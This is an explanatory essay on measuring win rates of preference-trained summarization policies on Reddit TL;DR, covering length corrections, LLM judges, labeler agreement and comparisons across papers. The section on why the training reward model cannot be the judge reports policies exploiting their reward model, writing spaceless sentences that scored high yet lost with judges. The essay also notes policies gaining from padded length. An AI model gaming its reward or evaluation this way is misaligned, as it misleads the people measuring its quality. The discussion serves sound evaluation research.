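Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted it to their human comparisons, using which policy wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. If A and B have strengths a and b, the model is

ln(odds that the judge prefers A's summary) = a − b + c × ln(length of A's summary / length of B's summary)

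Without the last term, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The coefficient c measures how much extra length helps. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the logarithm to zero, as if both summaries were equally long, and applied the Bradley–Terry formula to a − b.

Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against the author references from about 70% to about 65%. The log-odds fell by 0.23, from 0.85 to 0.62, which is roughly c times the typical log ratio of the lengths. If the policy's summaries were 25% longer than the references, a figure chosen only for illustration, the log ratio would be 0.22 and c would be about 1.

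With c equal to 1, the odds are multiplied by the length ratio. The policy's odds of winning are 2.33 before the correction, and dividing by 1.25 gives 1.87, or a 65% win rate. If two summaries were otherwise equally good and one was 25% longer, labelers would choose the longer one 56% of the time. On pairs from the same model, they chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time, which is consistent with this, though the typical length difference in those pairs may not have been 25%.

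With an effect of this size, a policy that summarizes no better than the Reddit authors would win two thirds of its comparisons just by writing 48-token summaries against 24-token references. If the real policy's summaries were actually 40% longer than the references, c would be about 0.7, and doubling the length would give such a policy a 62% win rate.

The smaller policy's win rate also dropped by about 5 points, from 61% to about 56%. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the preference-trained policy and the SFT model. If that SFT model scored 43%, as the larger one did, the gap would be 27 points, and length would account for about 9 of them. The policy's drop accounts for only 5, so controlling for length would have to raise the SFT model's win rate by about 4 points, which would mean that its summaries were shorter than the references.

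Using one coefficient for every policy is a strong assumption. Stiennon and colleagues estimated separate length effects when they rated summaries of news articles on their seven-point scale, and these differed widely:

| Model (6.7 billion parameters, trained on Reddit) | Average length in characters | Average rating | Rating gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
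| Preference-trained policy | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |

Shortening the policy's summaries to 127 characters would lower their score by 0.42 points if the score changes with length at the policy's own rate, or by 0.18 points at the SFT model's rate. Length would therefore account for half or about a fifth of the 0.84-point gap, and the policy would stay ahead in both cases.

### Comparing summaries of similar length

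Another approach is to group the comparisons by length ratio and calculate a win rate for each group. Huang and colleagues did this for their SFT and PPO models, with GPT-3.5 as judge. The PPO summaries were generally longer, but PPO had a higher win rate than SFT at every length ratio, so length does not account for the whole improvement.

They also tested reward whitening, an optional step that divides the rewards in each training batch by their standard deviation. Policies trained with whitening wrote shorter summaries and won less often overall, but at matched lengths they did about as well as those trained without it. Whitening therefore lowered the overall win rate mostly by making the summaries shorter.

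The PPO policies' win rate rose with the length ratio. Huang and colleagues suggest that either GPT-3.5 is biased toward longer summaries or longer summaries better match human preferences. Their prompt for the judge listed accuracy, coverage and coherence as criteria, but not brevity.

The quality of the references may also contribute to a high win rate at high length ratios. If a policy always writes close to the limit, the ratio depends mostly on the length of the Reddit author's TL;DR and is highest for the shortest ones. Stiennon and colleagues' filter removed TL;DRs under 24 tokens, but those just above the cutoff may still be written less carefully than longer ones, which would make them easier to beat. The regression has the same problem, since c would include some of the difference in the authors' care, and the correction would be too large.

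Matching also discards data. If a policy writes about 45 tokens for every post, its summaries can be matched only with TL;DRs of about that length, and the people who wrote those may be more careful than other posters.

Park and colleagues matched whole policies by average length. They changed DPO so that it subtracts a penalty of α for every token from the reward it maximizes. During training, the probability that people prefer the chosen summary becomes

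P(chosen preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂ + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected))))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards that the policy's probabilities imply for the chosen and the rejected summary. If the chosen summary is longer, the length term already explains part of people's preference, so the example changes the policy less. If the chosen summary is shorter, the example changes it more.

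GPT-4 compared 256 summaries from each policy with the summaries labelers had preferred in the dataset. With other settings unchanged, the length penalty made summaries much shorter and lowered the win rate slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Among policies whose summaries had the same average length, those trained with the length penalty had win rates close to 15% higher. Ordinary DPO can also produce short summaries if a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the SFT model, but this also limits other improvements.

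### Keeping summaries within a limit

A language model stops writing when it produces a special end-of-text token. Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released policy always ended with this token and had fewer than 48 tokens. They suspect that, in the original training, the policy wrote 48 tokens for every post and the software discarded everything after the first end-of-text token. They also suspect that a summary without an end-of-text token got a fixed score of −1 instead of the reward model's score.

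The reward model also needs the token, because it is trained to score a summary only at that point. The fixed score of −1 gives unfinished summaries a defined reward and penalizes running past the limit for any policy that can write summaries that score higher. But two summaries that Huang and colleagues print from their smallest SFT model scored −3.4 and −4.0 on their largest reward model, so a weak policy could sometimes score higher by not finishing. Their final PPO policies still always learned to stop.

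Software often pads short texts to a common length, and many programs use the end-of-text token as padding. SFT then ignores every end-of-text token, including the real one at the end of the summary, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues therefore use a separate padding token.

Researchers can also enforce a length limit in the evaluation. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, counted any summary over 48 words as a loss and told the policies to stay under that limit. They also asked the judge, GPT-4o, for a "precise and concise" summary, without specifying how much brevity should count. Their method, OTPO, is a version of DPO that gives more weight to tokens whose meaning the chosen and rejected summaries share. Over 256 posts, its win rate against the base model was 8.6 percentage points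 higher than the next best method's. That difference is roughly twice its standard error if the two results were independent.

A hard cap on length is easy to apply and stops a policy from winning with very long summaries. It doesn't control for length below the cap, where a 47-word summary can still beat a 25-word one by covering more. It also makes a 49-word summary lose however good it is, so some of the difference between methods may reflect how well they follow the length instruction.

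It also matters whether length is limited in words or tokens. Many words take more than one token, so 48 words is a looser limit than the 48 tokens of the 2020 test. One of Huang and colleagues' smallest policies, trained too hard against its reward model, wrote whole sentences without spaces, which a program that counts words by spaces would each count as one word.

### The correction in chatbot benchmarks

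The problem is worse in *AlpacaEval*, whose general requests have no length limit. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for it with a regression much like the one from 2020. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the regression predicts the judge's choice from the request, the model and the difference in length between the model's answer and the baseline's. Setting that difference to zero and averaging over the requests gives the length-controlled win rate.

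Including the request would help on Reddit too. If several policies summarize the same posts, a separate term for each post can account for the quality of its reference, so c no longer has to.

The length correction brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of a large public vote. This suggests that much of the effect it removed came from the judge having a stronger bias toward length than the voters did.

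It can also change which method looks best. Li and colleagues trained the same Llama-3-8B model with five methods and compared the results on AlpacaEval:

| Method | Average answer length | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2,168 | 51.5% | 48.1% |
| LDDPO | 2,036 | 51.7% | 52.1% |
| SamPO | 1,806 | 46.3% | 52.2% |
| OTPO | 1,791 | 47.6% | 53.4% |
| SimPO | 1,756 | 40.7% | 47.6% |

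DPO's answers are 21% longer than OTPO's, and its win rate is 4 points higher before correcting for length but 5 points lower after. With different training data, the length penalty from Park and colleagues lowered DPO's raw win rate from 27.5% to 22.5%, but its length-controlled win rate barely changed, from 27.9% to 28.2%.

A length-controlled win rate can still depend on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) tested a single model trained to obey length instructions, varying only the requested length. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. A regression with one simple length term cannot describe every way longer answers differ from shorter ones, and a team could still raise its score by tuning its model's answer length.

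### Whether extra coverage should count

The main objection to these corrections is that they can remove real differences in quality. If two summaries are both within the length limit, the one that includes more of what matters is better. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens. They also told labelers to value concision, so labelers who chose the longer summary had already taken the drawback of extra words into account.

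The beach date example shows how the correction can go wrong. In the policy's longer summary, the detail about the bicycles is useful information and the thanks are padding, but the regression accounts only for their length. It removes the average benefit of extra words, regardless of what they add to a particular summary.

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* offers some support for the objection. It divides win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in an answer. In controlled experiments, length affected language model judges through information mass rather than word count alone, so equalizing length also removes some of the credit for informing the reader. But more information does not always make a summary better, because a summary is meant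 to leave out most of what is in the source.

The strongest reason to correct for length is that a policy can learn to write longer summaries without getting better at summarizing. If asking an SFT model for ten more tokens would raise its win rate by several points, a new training method should not get credit for the same gain. A Reddit author who stopped at 25 tokens also had no reason to continue to the 48-token limit.

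The uncorrected win rate is the better measure for someone who has a fixed amount of space and does not mind using all of it. Someone who wants to know whether a training method improved the selection of content and the wording needs the comparison at equal length. Stiennon and colleagues' larger policy beats the Reddit authors' TL;DRs on both measures, with a win rate of 70% uncorrected and about 65% at equal length. A policy that fell from 54% to 49% would beat the TL;DRs only on the uncorrected measure.

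*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests have no well-defined right length and that evaluators should state the length they want. On Reddit posts, a researcher could tell the policy to use no more tokens than the author did. If the policy followed this limit, the two summaries of each post would be similar in length and could be compared without a regression. But if the author left out half the story in a 24-token summary, the policy would also be limited to 24 tokens, when a good summary might need more.

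## Choosing and checking the judge

Rafailov and colleagues print two summaries of a Reddit post along with GPT-4's verdict. The user loves pasta, has read about a high-fiber brand with little more than half the usual calories, and wonders what the catch is. The PPO policy's summary begins with the user wanting to lose weight, and the DPO policy's begins with cutting back on calories. GPT-4 chose DPO's summary, partly because it did not assume "the need for weight loss". But the post comes from r/loseit, a forum for people who want to lose weight, so a judge who knows the forum might accept PPO's version. That judge might also object that DPO's summary calls pasta one of the user's main sources of calories, which the post does not say. Both verdicts are defensible, and if judges differ consistently in such choices, the win rate depends on which judge the researchers use.

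### Labelers who rewarded copying

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labelers from Scale AI preferred the trained model's summary to the Reddit author's TL;DR on 96% of posts. They preferred the post's first three sentences to the TL;DR on 97%. The researchers found the 96% worrisome and concluded that the labelers were not judging the kind of quality they had in mind.

The model mostly copied whole sentences from the post, skipping greetings and other preamble. This helped keep its summaries truthful. Of 30 that the researchers checked, 26 made only statements the post supported, compared with 8 of 30 for the SFT model. The labelers were told to penalize information not in the post but were told nothing about copying, which gave them a convenient sign of accuracy. The researchers also collected labels while the model was training, which made it hard to catch careless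 labeling in time.

Two features of the test probably made the lead look larger. The model summaries shown to labelers were about 55 to 75 tokens long, while half of the TL;DRs in the unfiltered corpus have 22 words or fewer. Three labelers also voted on each pair, and a majority vote exaggerates a lead. If each labeler independently had an 88% chance of preferring the model's summary, the majority would prefer it on 96% of posts.

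The researchers later measured how often people chose the same summary as the best of four. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, two labelers 46%, and a researcher and a labeler 38%, compared with 25% for random choices. The labelers may have shared a standard that differed from the researchers', although the 38% has a margin of error of 5 points. The paper's main text gives 46% for agreement between researchers and labelers, a figure apparently taken from the wrong row of the paper's table.

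### Training labelers to agree

Stiennon and colleagues began their closer training of labelers with paid practice comparisons. For some of these, the labelers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough could continue. After that, 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and discuss disagreements. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room and dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

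In the comparisons behind the 61% and 43% win rates, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, with a margin of error of 3 points, and with each other equally often. Choosing at random would give 50%. On a set of pairs from one SFT model, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time and labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, so perfect agreement is not a realistic target. When the researchers discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%.

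This agreement comes partly from how the researchers selected and trained the labelers. They defined a good summary "according to our judgments" and kept the labelers who learned to apply that definition. The resulting win rates measure quality by a clear and consistent standard, but ordinary Reddit readers might prefer different summaries.

Random disagreement also affects the size of a win rate. Suppose that all labelers share the same preferences but each picks the wrong summary on a share e of pairs. Then

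measured win rate = e + (1 − 2e) × win rate without errors

If two labelers each pick the wrong summary with probability e, independently of each other, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 73% implies that e is about 16%, and a measured win rate of 61% would be 66% without those errors. Real labelers disagree mostly on close pairs, and sometimes because their tastes differ, so the corrected figure is only a rough guide. Still, a more consistent judge can find a bigger lead for the same policy without being biased toward it.

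Researchers can reduce such errors by collecting several verdicts on each pair. In Stiennon and colleagues' training data, taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The team usually collected only one verdict per pair because they preferred to cover more pairs.

### Reading the summary before the post

Stiennon and colleagues' labelers wrote down what a summary seemed to mean before they saw the post. This step matters most for Reddit authors' own TL;DRs, because they are written for people who can see the post.

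The 22-year-old who has fallen for a friend writes in his TL;DR that he "admitted it" and wants it to disappear. Someone who reads only that might think he told the friend, when he actually told his girlfriend, or that he wants the relationship to end, when he wants his feelings to go away. A labeler who writes down such a misreading before seeing the post will notice the mistake on reading it, while one who reads the post first already knows what the line means and may not notice that it is unclear.

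Stiennon and colleagues' labelers explained what each summary meant before they read the post, but model judges usually skip this step. Rafailov and colleagues' prompts give GPT-4 the post before the two summaries, so GPT-4 can use the post to fill gaps in an author's TL;DR. This may make it judge the TL;DRs more leniently than the labelers did. Researchers could imitate the labelers' procedure by first asking the model, in a separate request without the post, to explain what each summary means, and then including these explanations when they ask for the verdict.

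### How well GPT-4 matched people

Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford. Summaries from the PPO policy at temperature 0, its best setting, were compared with summaries from the DPO policy at temperature 0.25, the SFT model at temperature 0.25, and the PPO policy at temperature 1, where it writes much worse.

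GPT-4 judged the same matchups with two prompts. With the simple prompt, it had to choose the summary that did better at "summarizing the most important points" of the post. The concise prompt added that the summary should leave out unimportant details and that a good summary is "both precise and concise". With both prompts, GPT-4 had to compare the summaries in one sentence and then answer A or B.

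| | DPO | SFT model | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate over PPO at temperature 0: GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate over PPO at temperature 0: GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate over PPO at temperature 0: people | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4 with the simple prompt agrees with a person | 70% | 77% | 86% |
| GPT-4 with the concise prompt agrees with a person | 67% | 79% | 85% |
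| Two people agree | 65% | not measured | 87% |
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |

The numbers in the last row are counts of judgments, although the paper labels them "respondents". Two volunteers judged each pair in the DPO and PPO comparisons, so the results cover fewer pairs than judgments and are less certain than if each judgment had been of a different pair.

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and Rafailov and colleagues concluded that it was a reasonable substitute. The evidence is strongest for DPO, where the result was close. In the last comparison, a judge who always chose PPO at temperature 0 would have agreed with people 83% of the time, so GPT-4's agreement rates of 85% and 86% are weaker evidence than they appear.

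A judge can also agree with people more often and still give a less accurate win rate. In the DPO comparison, GPT-4 agreed with people 70% of the time with the simple prompt and 67% with the concise one, but with the simple prompt it favored PPO overall, while people preferred DPO. By the table's figures, GPT-4 with the simple prompt disagreed with people on 30 of every 100 judgments, choosing PPO in 20.5 of these and DPO in 9.5. With the concise prompt it disagreed on 33, but it chose PPO in 18.5 and DPO in 14.5, so the disagreements largely canceled out.

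In all three comparisons and with both prompts, GPT-4 chose PPO's temperature 0 summaries more often than people did. With the simple prompt, this was partly because GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. When GPT-4 and a volunteer disagreed in the comparison with the SFT model, GPT-4 chose PPO's summary about three times as often as the SFT model's.

Random human error explains some of this. With 87% agreement between people, the formula above corrects their win rate for PPO at temperature 1 from 17% to 12%, which matches GPT-4's figure with the concise prompt. For DPO, however, it raises their win rate from 58% to 65%, further from GPT-4's 54%.

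Rafailov and colleagues used the concise prompt for their main results because its win rates were closer to those from human judges. They chose it using the same data they present as evidence for it, so it would probably match people slightly less well on new pairs. The volunteers had answered the simple question, so GPT-4 needed extra instructions to judge as they did.

Later papers do not always use the better prompt. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used the simple prompt to judge Reddit summaries in *β-DPO*, which proposes a version of DPO that adjusts to the quality of the preference data. They report that only their method won more than 50% of comparisons with the chosen summaries at every temperature. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, changing the prompt moved DPO's win rate from 47% to 54%, so whether a method passes 50% can depend on the prompt's wording.

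GPT-4's one-sentence comparisons help researchers spot errors, but the comparisons can also be wrong. In a chatbot test in the same paper, one answer to "what is 7 plus 2" was nine, followed by a rambling account of an invented method of arithmetic. The other answer was "11", which GPT-4 chose and called accurate.

### Judging model text against human text

Rafailov and colleagues' headline win rates compare model summaries with Reddit authors' own TL;DRs, whereas their human study only compared summaries from different models. The study therefore supports using GPT-4 to compare models, but it does not test whether GPT-4 judges human-written TL;DRs fairly.

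Reddit authors use slang, make typos and leave out context, while preference-trained policies usually write cleaner English. A judge that prefers clean English is not necessarily biased, since Sotudeh and colleagues' human annotators also marked authors down for grammar mistakes, but it may weigh such faults too heavily. Stiennon and colleagues told labelers that a good summary keeps the style of the post and gave them a table translating Reddit terms into ordinary English, so slang alone should have had little effect on an author's ratings. Rafailov and colleagues did not mention style in their prompts.

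Other prompts would make the problem worse. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* uses GPT-4 to assess relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency, but it compares models with other models, which probably write about equally fluently. If the policy were compared with Reddit authors instead, the same criteria would give it credit for polish that Stiennon and colleagues' labelers were not asked to reward.

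Some results count against a very strong bias toward model-written text. GPT-4 gave the SFT model in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* a 48.5% win rate against the Reddit authors' TL;DRs, and a judge that strongly favored model-written text should have put it well above 50%. On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the human-written highlights to the DPO policy's summaries 64% of the time and to the PPO policy's 74% of the time. But neither result rules out a smaller bias. The SFT model imitates the Reddit authors' slang and carelessness, so a judge biased against those traits would penalize both summaries. The DPO and PPO policies were not trained on news and may have summarized it badly.

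A judge might also favor text that resembles its own. This is a serious concern when the judge or a closely related model wrote the policy's training summaries or chose between them, and less of a concern when the policy is a small open model trained on human comparisons.

Even a modest bias in the judge could raise a policy's win rate by 10 percentage points. If the judge's odds of choosing the policy's summary over the author's were 1.5 times what they should be, a policy with a true win rate of 50% would score 60%, and a score of 61% would mean a true win rate of only 51%. A bias of this size is plausible, because with the concise prompt GPT-4's odds of choosing PPO at temperature 0 were 1.2 to 1.6 times those of human judges.

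Researchers can measure this bias without collecting new human labels by using Stiennon and colleagues' published comparisons, about 28,000 of which set an author's TL;DR against a model's summary. They can run their judge on a sample and count how often it and the labelers chose the author's TL;DR. If the labelers chose it in 45% of pairs and the judge in 35%, the judge's odds of choosing the model's summary would be about 1.5 times the labelers' odds. If the sample had 1,000 pairs and the judge disagreed with the labelers on 30% of them, the standard error of the 10-point difference would be about 1.7 points.

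This check has two weaknesses. The model summaries date from 2020, so a judge might treat a newer policy's style differently, and a recent judge may have been trained on the published comparisons. A few hundred new human comparisons of the policy's own summaries with the Reddit authors' TL;DRs would address both.

### Order, ties and versions

Some judges tend to choose whichever summary comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose that a judge picks the first summary on 20% of pairs whatever it contains, and that the policy wins 70% of the rest. If the policy's summary always comes first, its win rate is

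0.8 × 70% + 20% = 76%

If the policy's summary always comes second, its win rate is 56%. Randomizing the order gives 66%, which favors neither side but is still closer to 50% than the 70% the policy would get from a judge who ignored order. Rafailov et al. and Wu et al. both randomize the order.

Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgments but shows how often the order decides the verdict. In the example, the 20% of pairs decided by order would each give one win and one loss. Counting them as ties worth half a win gives a win rate of 66% again, and leaving them out gives 70%. The 70% figure is correct here only because the example spreads the affected pairs evenly. Order is more likely to sway a real judge when the summaries are close in quality, so leaving those pairs out can exaggerate the winner's lead.

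In Shen and colleagues' test, people chose a winner for the pairs that GPT-4 had left undecided, so such pairs are not always real ties.

How often a judge declares a tie depends on its instructions. Rafailov and colleagues let volunteers answer "I can't tell" but asked them to do so rarely. The volunteers gave that answer in about 1% of judgments, which the researchers dropped. Neither GPT-4 prompt included that option.

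The version of a model judge also matters, because a company can change the model behind a name or withdraw an old version. Rafailov and colleagues specify gpt-4-0314, while Wu and colleagues write only "GPT-4". If a team judges one policy this year and another next year, part of the difference in win rates may come from a change in the judge. The safest solution is to save every summary and judge them all again with one version. An easier check, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used for their labelers, is to include the same SFT summaries and author references in every run.

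### Why the training reward model cannot be the judge

Two failed training runs show how far a policy can exploit its own reward model.

Huang and colleagues trained their smallest policy, a one-billion-parameter model, four times from different random starting points. In two of these runs, the policy moved unusually far from the SFT model and earned a higher total reward, but GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting summaries to the Reddit authors' TL;DRs less than 20% of the time. These two runs produced the sentences without spaces mentioned earlier, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

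The total reward already included a penalty for differing from the SFT model, roughly 2.5 points in one run and 4 in the other, so the reward model's own scores must have been high enough to outweigh it. If the reward model had also been the judge, the researchers would have picked the two failed runs as their best.

Before this stage of training, Huang and colleagues compared their reward models' choices with GPT-3.5's. The smallest model agreed only about 40% of the time, a warning sign because that is worse than chance. The two larger ones agreed 73% and 77% of the time. The smallest had still predicted human labelers' choices 63% of the time, so a check against the labelers alone would not have revealed the problem.

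The larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with the labelers, whose choices they predicted 67% and 69% of the time. Noise in the labelers' choices may explain the difference, but the reward models and GPT-3.5 may also share a preference that people hold less strongly, such as one for longer summaries. If so, a policy that exploits this preference to raise its reward would also do well with GPT-3.5 as judge.

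Human judges carry the same risk if their choices also trained the policy, as nostalgebraist pointed out about the 2020 results. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* calls this kind of evaluation "perilous". Its researchers had evaluated their model this way, so they printed samples of its summaries for readers to judge.

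## Reading and reporting published win rates

A published win rate depends on the policy, but also on the opponent, the length limit, the judge and the choice of posts. The table gives these details for six papers that test policies trained on Reddit posts. A dash means that the paper does not give the detail where it reports the result.

| Source | Year | Model and size | Opponent | Judge and prompt | Temperature | Length limit | Posts | Win rate |
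|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | 2020 | GPT-3-style, 1.3B to 13B | Author references | Trained labelers with written instructions | 0 | 48 tokens | – | PPO 61% (1.3B) and 70% (6.7B), SFT 43% (13B) |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-J, 6B | Author references | GPT-4 (gpt-4-0314), concise prompt | 0 | – | – | DPO 61%, PPO 57% |
| Rafailov and colleagues | 2023 | The same policies | CNN/DailyMail highlights | The same, reworded for news | 0 | – | – | DPO 36%, PPO 26% |
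| Huang and colleagues | 2024 | Pythia, 6.9B | Author references | GPT-3.5 Turbo; accuracy, coverage, coherence | – | 53 tokens | – | PPO nearly 80% |
| *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* | 2026 | Pythia, 2.8B | Author references | GPT-4 | – | 50 tokens | – | SFT 42.3%, RLOO 75.3%, RLOO with R2M 81.6% |
| *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* | 2026 | Gemma, 2B | SFT model | GPT-4; relevance, coherence, consistency, fluency | – | – | 5 draws of 50 | PPO 84.8%, with the new penalty 92.4% |
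| Banerjee and colleagues | 2026 | Llama-3.1, 8B | Chosen summaries | gpt-oss-20b | – | – | 2,048 | DPO 59% (human data), 72% (synthetic data) |

RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each summary's reward with the average reward of the other summaries the policy wrote for the same post. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes R2M, which keeps updating the reward model during training and gives it access to the policy's internal activations. The researchers trained the RLOO policy themselves, so its 75.3% win rate may differ from what other teams get with RLOO.

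Only the last two papers give the number of posts beside their results, and neither compares against the Reddit authors' TL;DRs. For the other four, a reader cannot calculate the sampling error from the text. For Stiennon and colleagues' paper, a reader can estimate it from the charts, where the error bars show one standard error. If the error bar at 61% extended 1.5 percentage points each way, for example, the result would be based on about 1,060 independent comparisons.

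The highest win rate against author references in the table is 81.6%, which leaves room for improvement. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* reports this figure alongside 92.9%, which is the relative increase from the SFT model's win rate of 42.3%. The 92.9% is easy to confuse with the 92.4%, which is a win rate over an SFT model.

### Why 61% and 80% do not rank two methods

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues reported win rates of 61% for DPO and 57% for PPO, with both policies trained from the same SFT model. A 2024 result for PPO was nearly 80%. The two PPO results differ by about 23 points, which is more than the gap between DPO's 61% and the 2024 PPO result. That gap therefore doesn't show that PPO is the better method.

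If the two PPO policies were equally good and their win rates differed only because the two teams tested them differently, then the later test tripled the odds of winning, raising PPO's win rate from 57% to 80%. If it also tripled the odds for the DPO policy, DPO's win rate would rise from 61% to about 82%, slightly above PPO's. The PPO policies were probably not equally good, so this calculation shows only that the published figures are compatible with DPO being the better method.

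The two tests take their references from the same source but differ in almost everything else. Rafailov and colleagues started from a publicly available SFT model and used GPT-4 as the judge, while Huang and colleagues trained their own SFT model and used GPT-3.5 Turbo. Huang and colleagues adapted the concise prompt and kept its request to leave out unimportant details, but they replaced the sentence about being "precise and concise" with an instruction to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence. That prompt gives less reason to mark down a long summary. Their figure of nearly 80% is also for the best of four 6.9B models trained with different random seeds.

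Huang and colleagues also trained DPO models on the same preference data, in the same order, as their reward models. At all three sizes, the DPO models were worse than the reward models at predicting labelers' choices. This is a fair comparison of prediction, but it does not show which method writes better summaries.

Comparing SFT models helps show how much the tests differ, because these models have had no preference training. The SFT model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* scored 42.3% against author references, and the one in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* scored 48.5%. Both papers used Pythia-2.8B models and GPT-4 as judge. If the 6-point difference came entirely from the tests, RLOO's 75.3% would correspond to about 80% on the second paper's test. Some of the difference may instead come from better SFT training.

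The name of an algorithm also leaves out a lot. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, the researchers combined RLOO with five versions of the reward model:

| Reward model used with RLOO | Win rate against author references |
|---|---|
| Given the policy's activations but never updated | 50.6% |
| Original, with only its final scoring layer updated during training | 66.9% |
| Original, with further training beforehand | 67.3% |
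| Original | 75.3% |
| R2M | 81.6% |

The algorithm, the starting model and the opponent stayed the same, but the win rate varied by 31 points. Reporting only "RLOO, 67%" would make the method look much weaker than reporting "RLOO, 82%".

Length limits are also hard to compare because papers count tokens differently. Huang and colleagues found that the longest author references are 48 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and 53 with Pythia's. Their limit of 53 is therefore equivalent to the original limit of 48. If the limit of 50 in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* also counts Pythia tokens, it is equivalent to about 45 GPT-2 tokens, which is stricter than the original.

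Win rates depend heavily on the opponent. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, recent models such as GPT-5.4 won at most 34% of comparisons with human summaries, and at most 30% when language models judged. OpenAI's 1.3B policy from 2020 won 61% against Reddit authors' TL;DRs. Readers who know these models won't conclude that the 2020 policy is the better summarizer, but they could make that mistake when two unfamiliar methods score 61% and 80% against different opponents.

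Results from the same test are much safer to compare, such as 61% against 57% for DPO and PPO, or 81.6% against 75.3% for R2M and ordinary RLOO. Even then, the amount of training may differ. Banerjee and colleagues matched human and synthetic data by cost instead of by number of examples. They estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a synthetic one about 2 cents. The 59% required 10,000 human comparisons, or $13,000 at that price. The 72% is the best result from synthetic budgets of up to $1,000, which buys about 50,000 comparisons. The result supports buying synthetic data when money is limited, but it doesn't show that a single synthetic comparison improves a model more than a single human one.

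A weak baseline can also hide a difference between two policies in the same paper. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* changes the penalty that keeps a policy close to its SFT model, so that replacing a word with a similar one is penalized less. When the researchers trained the larger Gemma-7B with the ordinary penalty and with the new one, both policies beat the 2B SFT model 94.8% of the time. Against the 2B PPO policy, a stronger baseline, the policy trained with the ordinary penalty won 66.8% of the time and the one trained with the new penalty won 71.2%.

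### The same policy at 61% and 36%

Rafailov and colleagues also tried their Reddit-trained policies on CNN/DailyMail news articles, without training them on news. GPT-4 compared the policies' summaries with the news sites' own highlights. The prompt was the same as for Reddit except that "news article" replaced "forum post". DPO's win rate fell from 61% on Reddit to 36% on news, and PPO's fell from 57% to 26%.

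DPO's 25-point drop cannot come from the policy, the judge or the temperature, since none of them changed. But the references, their length and the kind of text all changed at once, and each could have lowered the win rate.

Better references are the most obvious explanation, but the evidence is mixed. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated the highlights only slightly above news summaries from a policy trained on Reddit (5.54 against 5.25), and many highlights had the faults described earlier. GPT-4 may have penalized those faults less than the labelers did.

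The news articles were also unfamiliar to the policies, which had been trained on informal first-person stories. In Stiennon and colleagues' ratings, the SFT model trained on Reddit scored 4.41 on news, while one of the same size trained on news scored 5.40. The gap gives a rough idea of the effect, but the Reddit model also received less of each article, at most 512 tokens compared with up to 1,999 for the news model.

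But much of that one-point gap probably comes from length. The news model's summaries averaged 300 characters and the Reddit model's only 127. At the rate given earlier, 0.38 points for every 100 extra characters, the Reddit model would have scored about 5.07 at 300 characters. That would leave about a third of a point to be explained by unfamiliar text and shortened articles. The estimate is very rough because it assumes the trend continues far beyond the lengths the Reddit model usually wrote.

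Length also matters when policies are compared with the highlights, which average 314 characters. On the same articles, Stiennon and colleagues' preference-trained policies wrote summaries of 166 to 175 characters, little more than half as long. On Reddit, by contrast, preference-trained policies usually write longer summaries than the post's author.

A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Assume, as in the earlier estimate for labelers, that the odds of winning are proportional to the ratio of the two lengths. Suppose also that the DPO policy's summaries were 25% longer than the Reddit authors' but only 56% as long as the highlights. The change in length would then multiply its odds by 0.56/1.25, or 0.45:

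odds on Reddit = 0.61 / 0.39 = 1.56

odds after the change in length = 1.56 × 0.45 = 0.70, a win rate of 41%

Under these assumptions, length accounts for 20 of the 25 points. However, the lengths come from other policies, and the assumed effect of length comes from human judgments of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 was instructed to prefer concise summaries, so length may have affected its judgments less. Longer references could therefore explain most of the drop, but the calculation doesn't establish that they did.

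Researchers could separate the three causes by changing one thing at a time. They could train the same method on news and test it against the same highlights to measure the effect of unfamiliar text. They could have people shorten the highlights to the policy's usual length without changing the main points. And they could pay writers for new summaries of the same length as the highlights to see how much reference quality matters.

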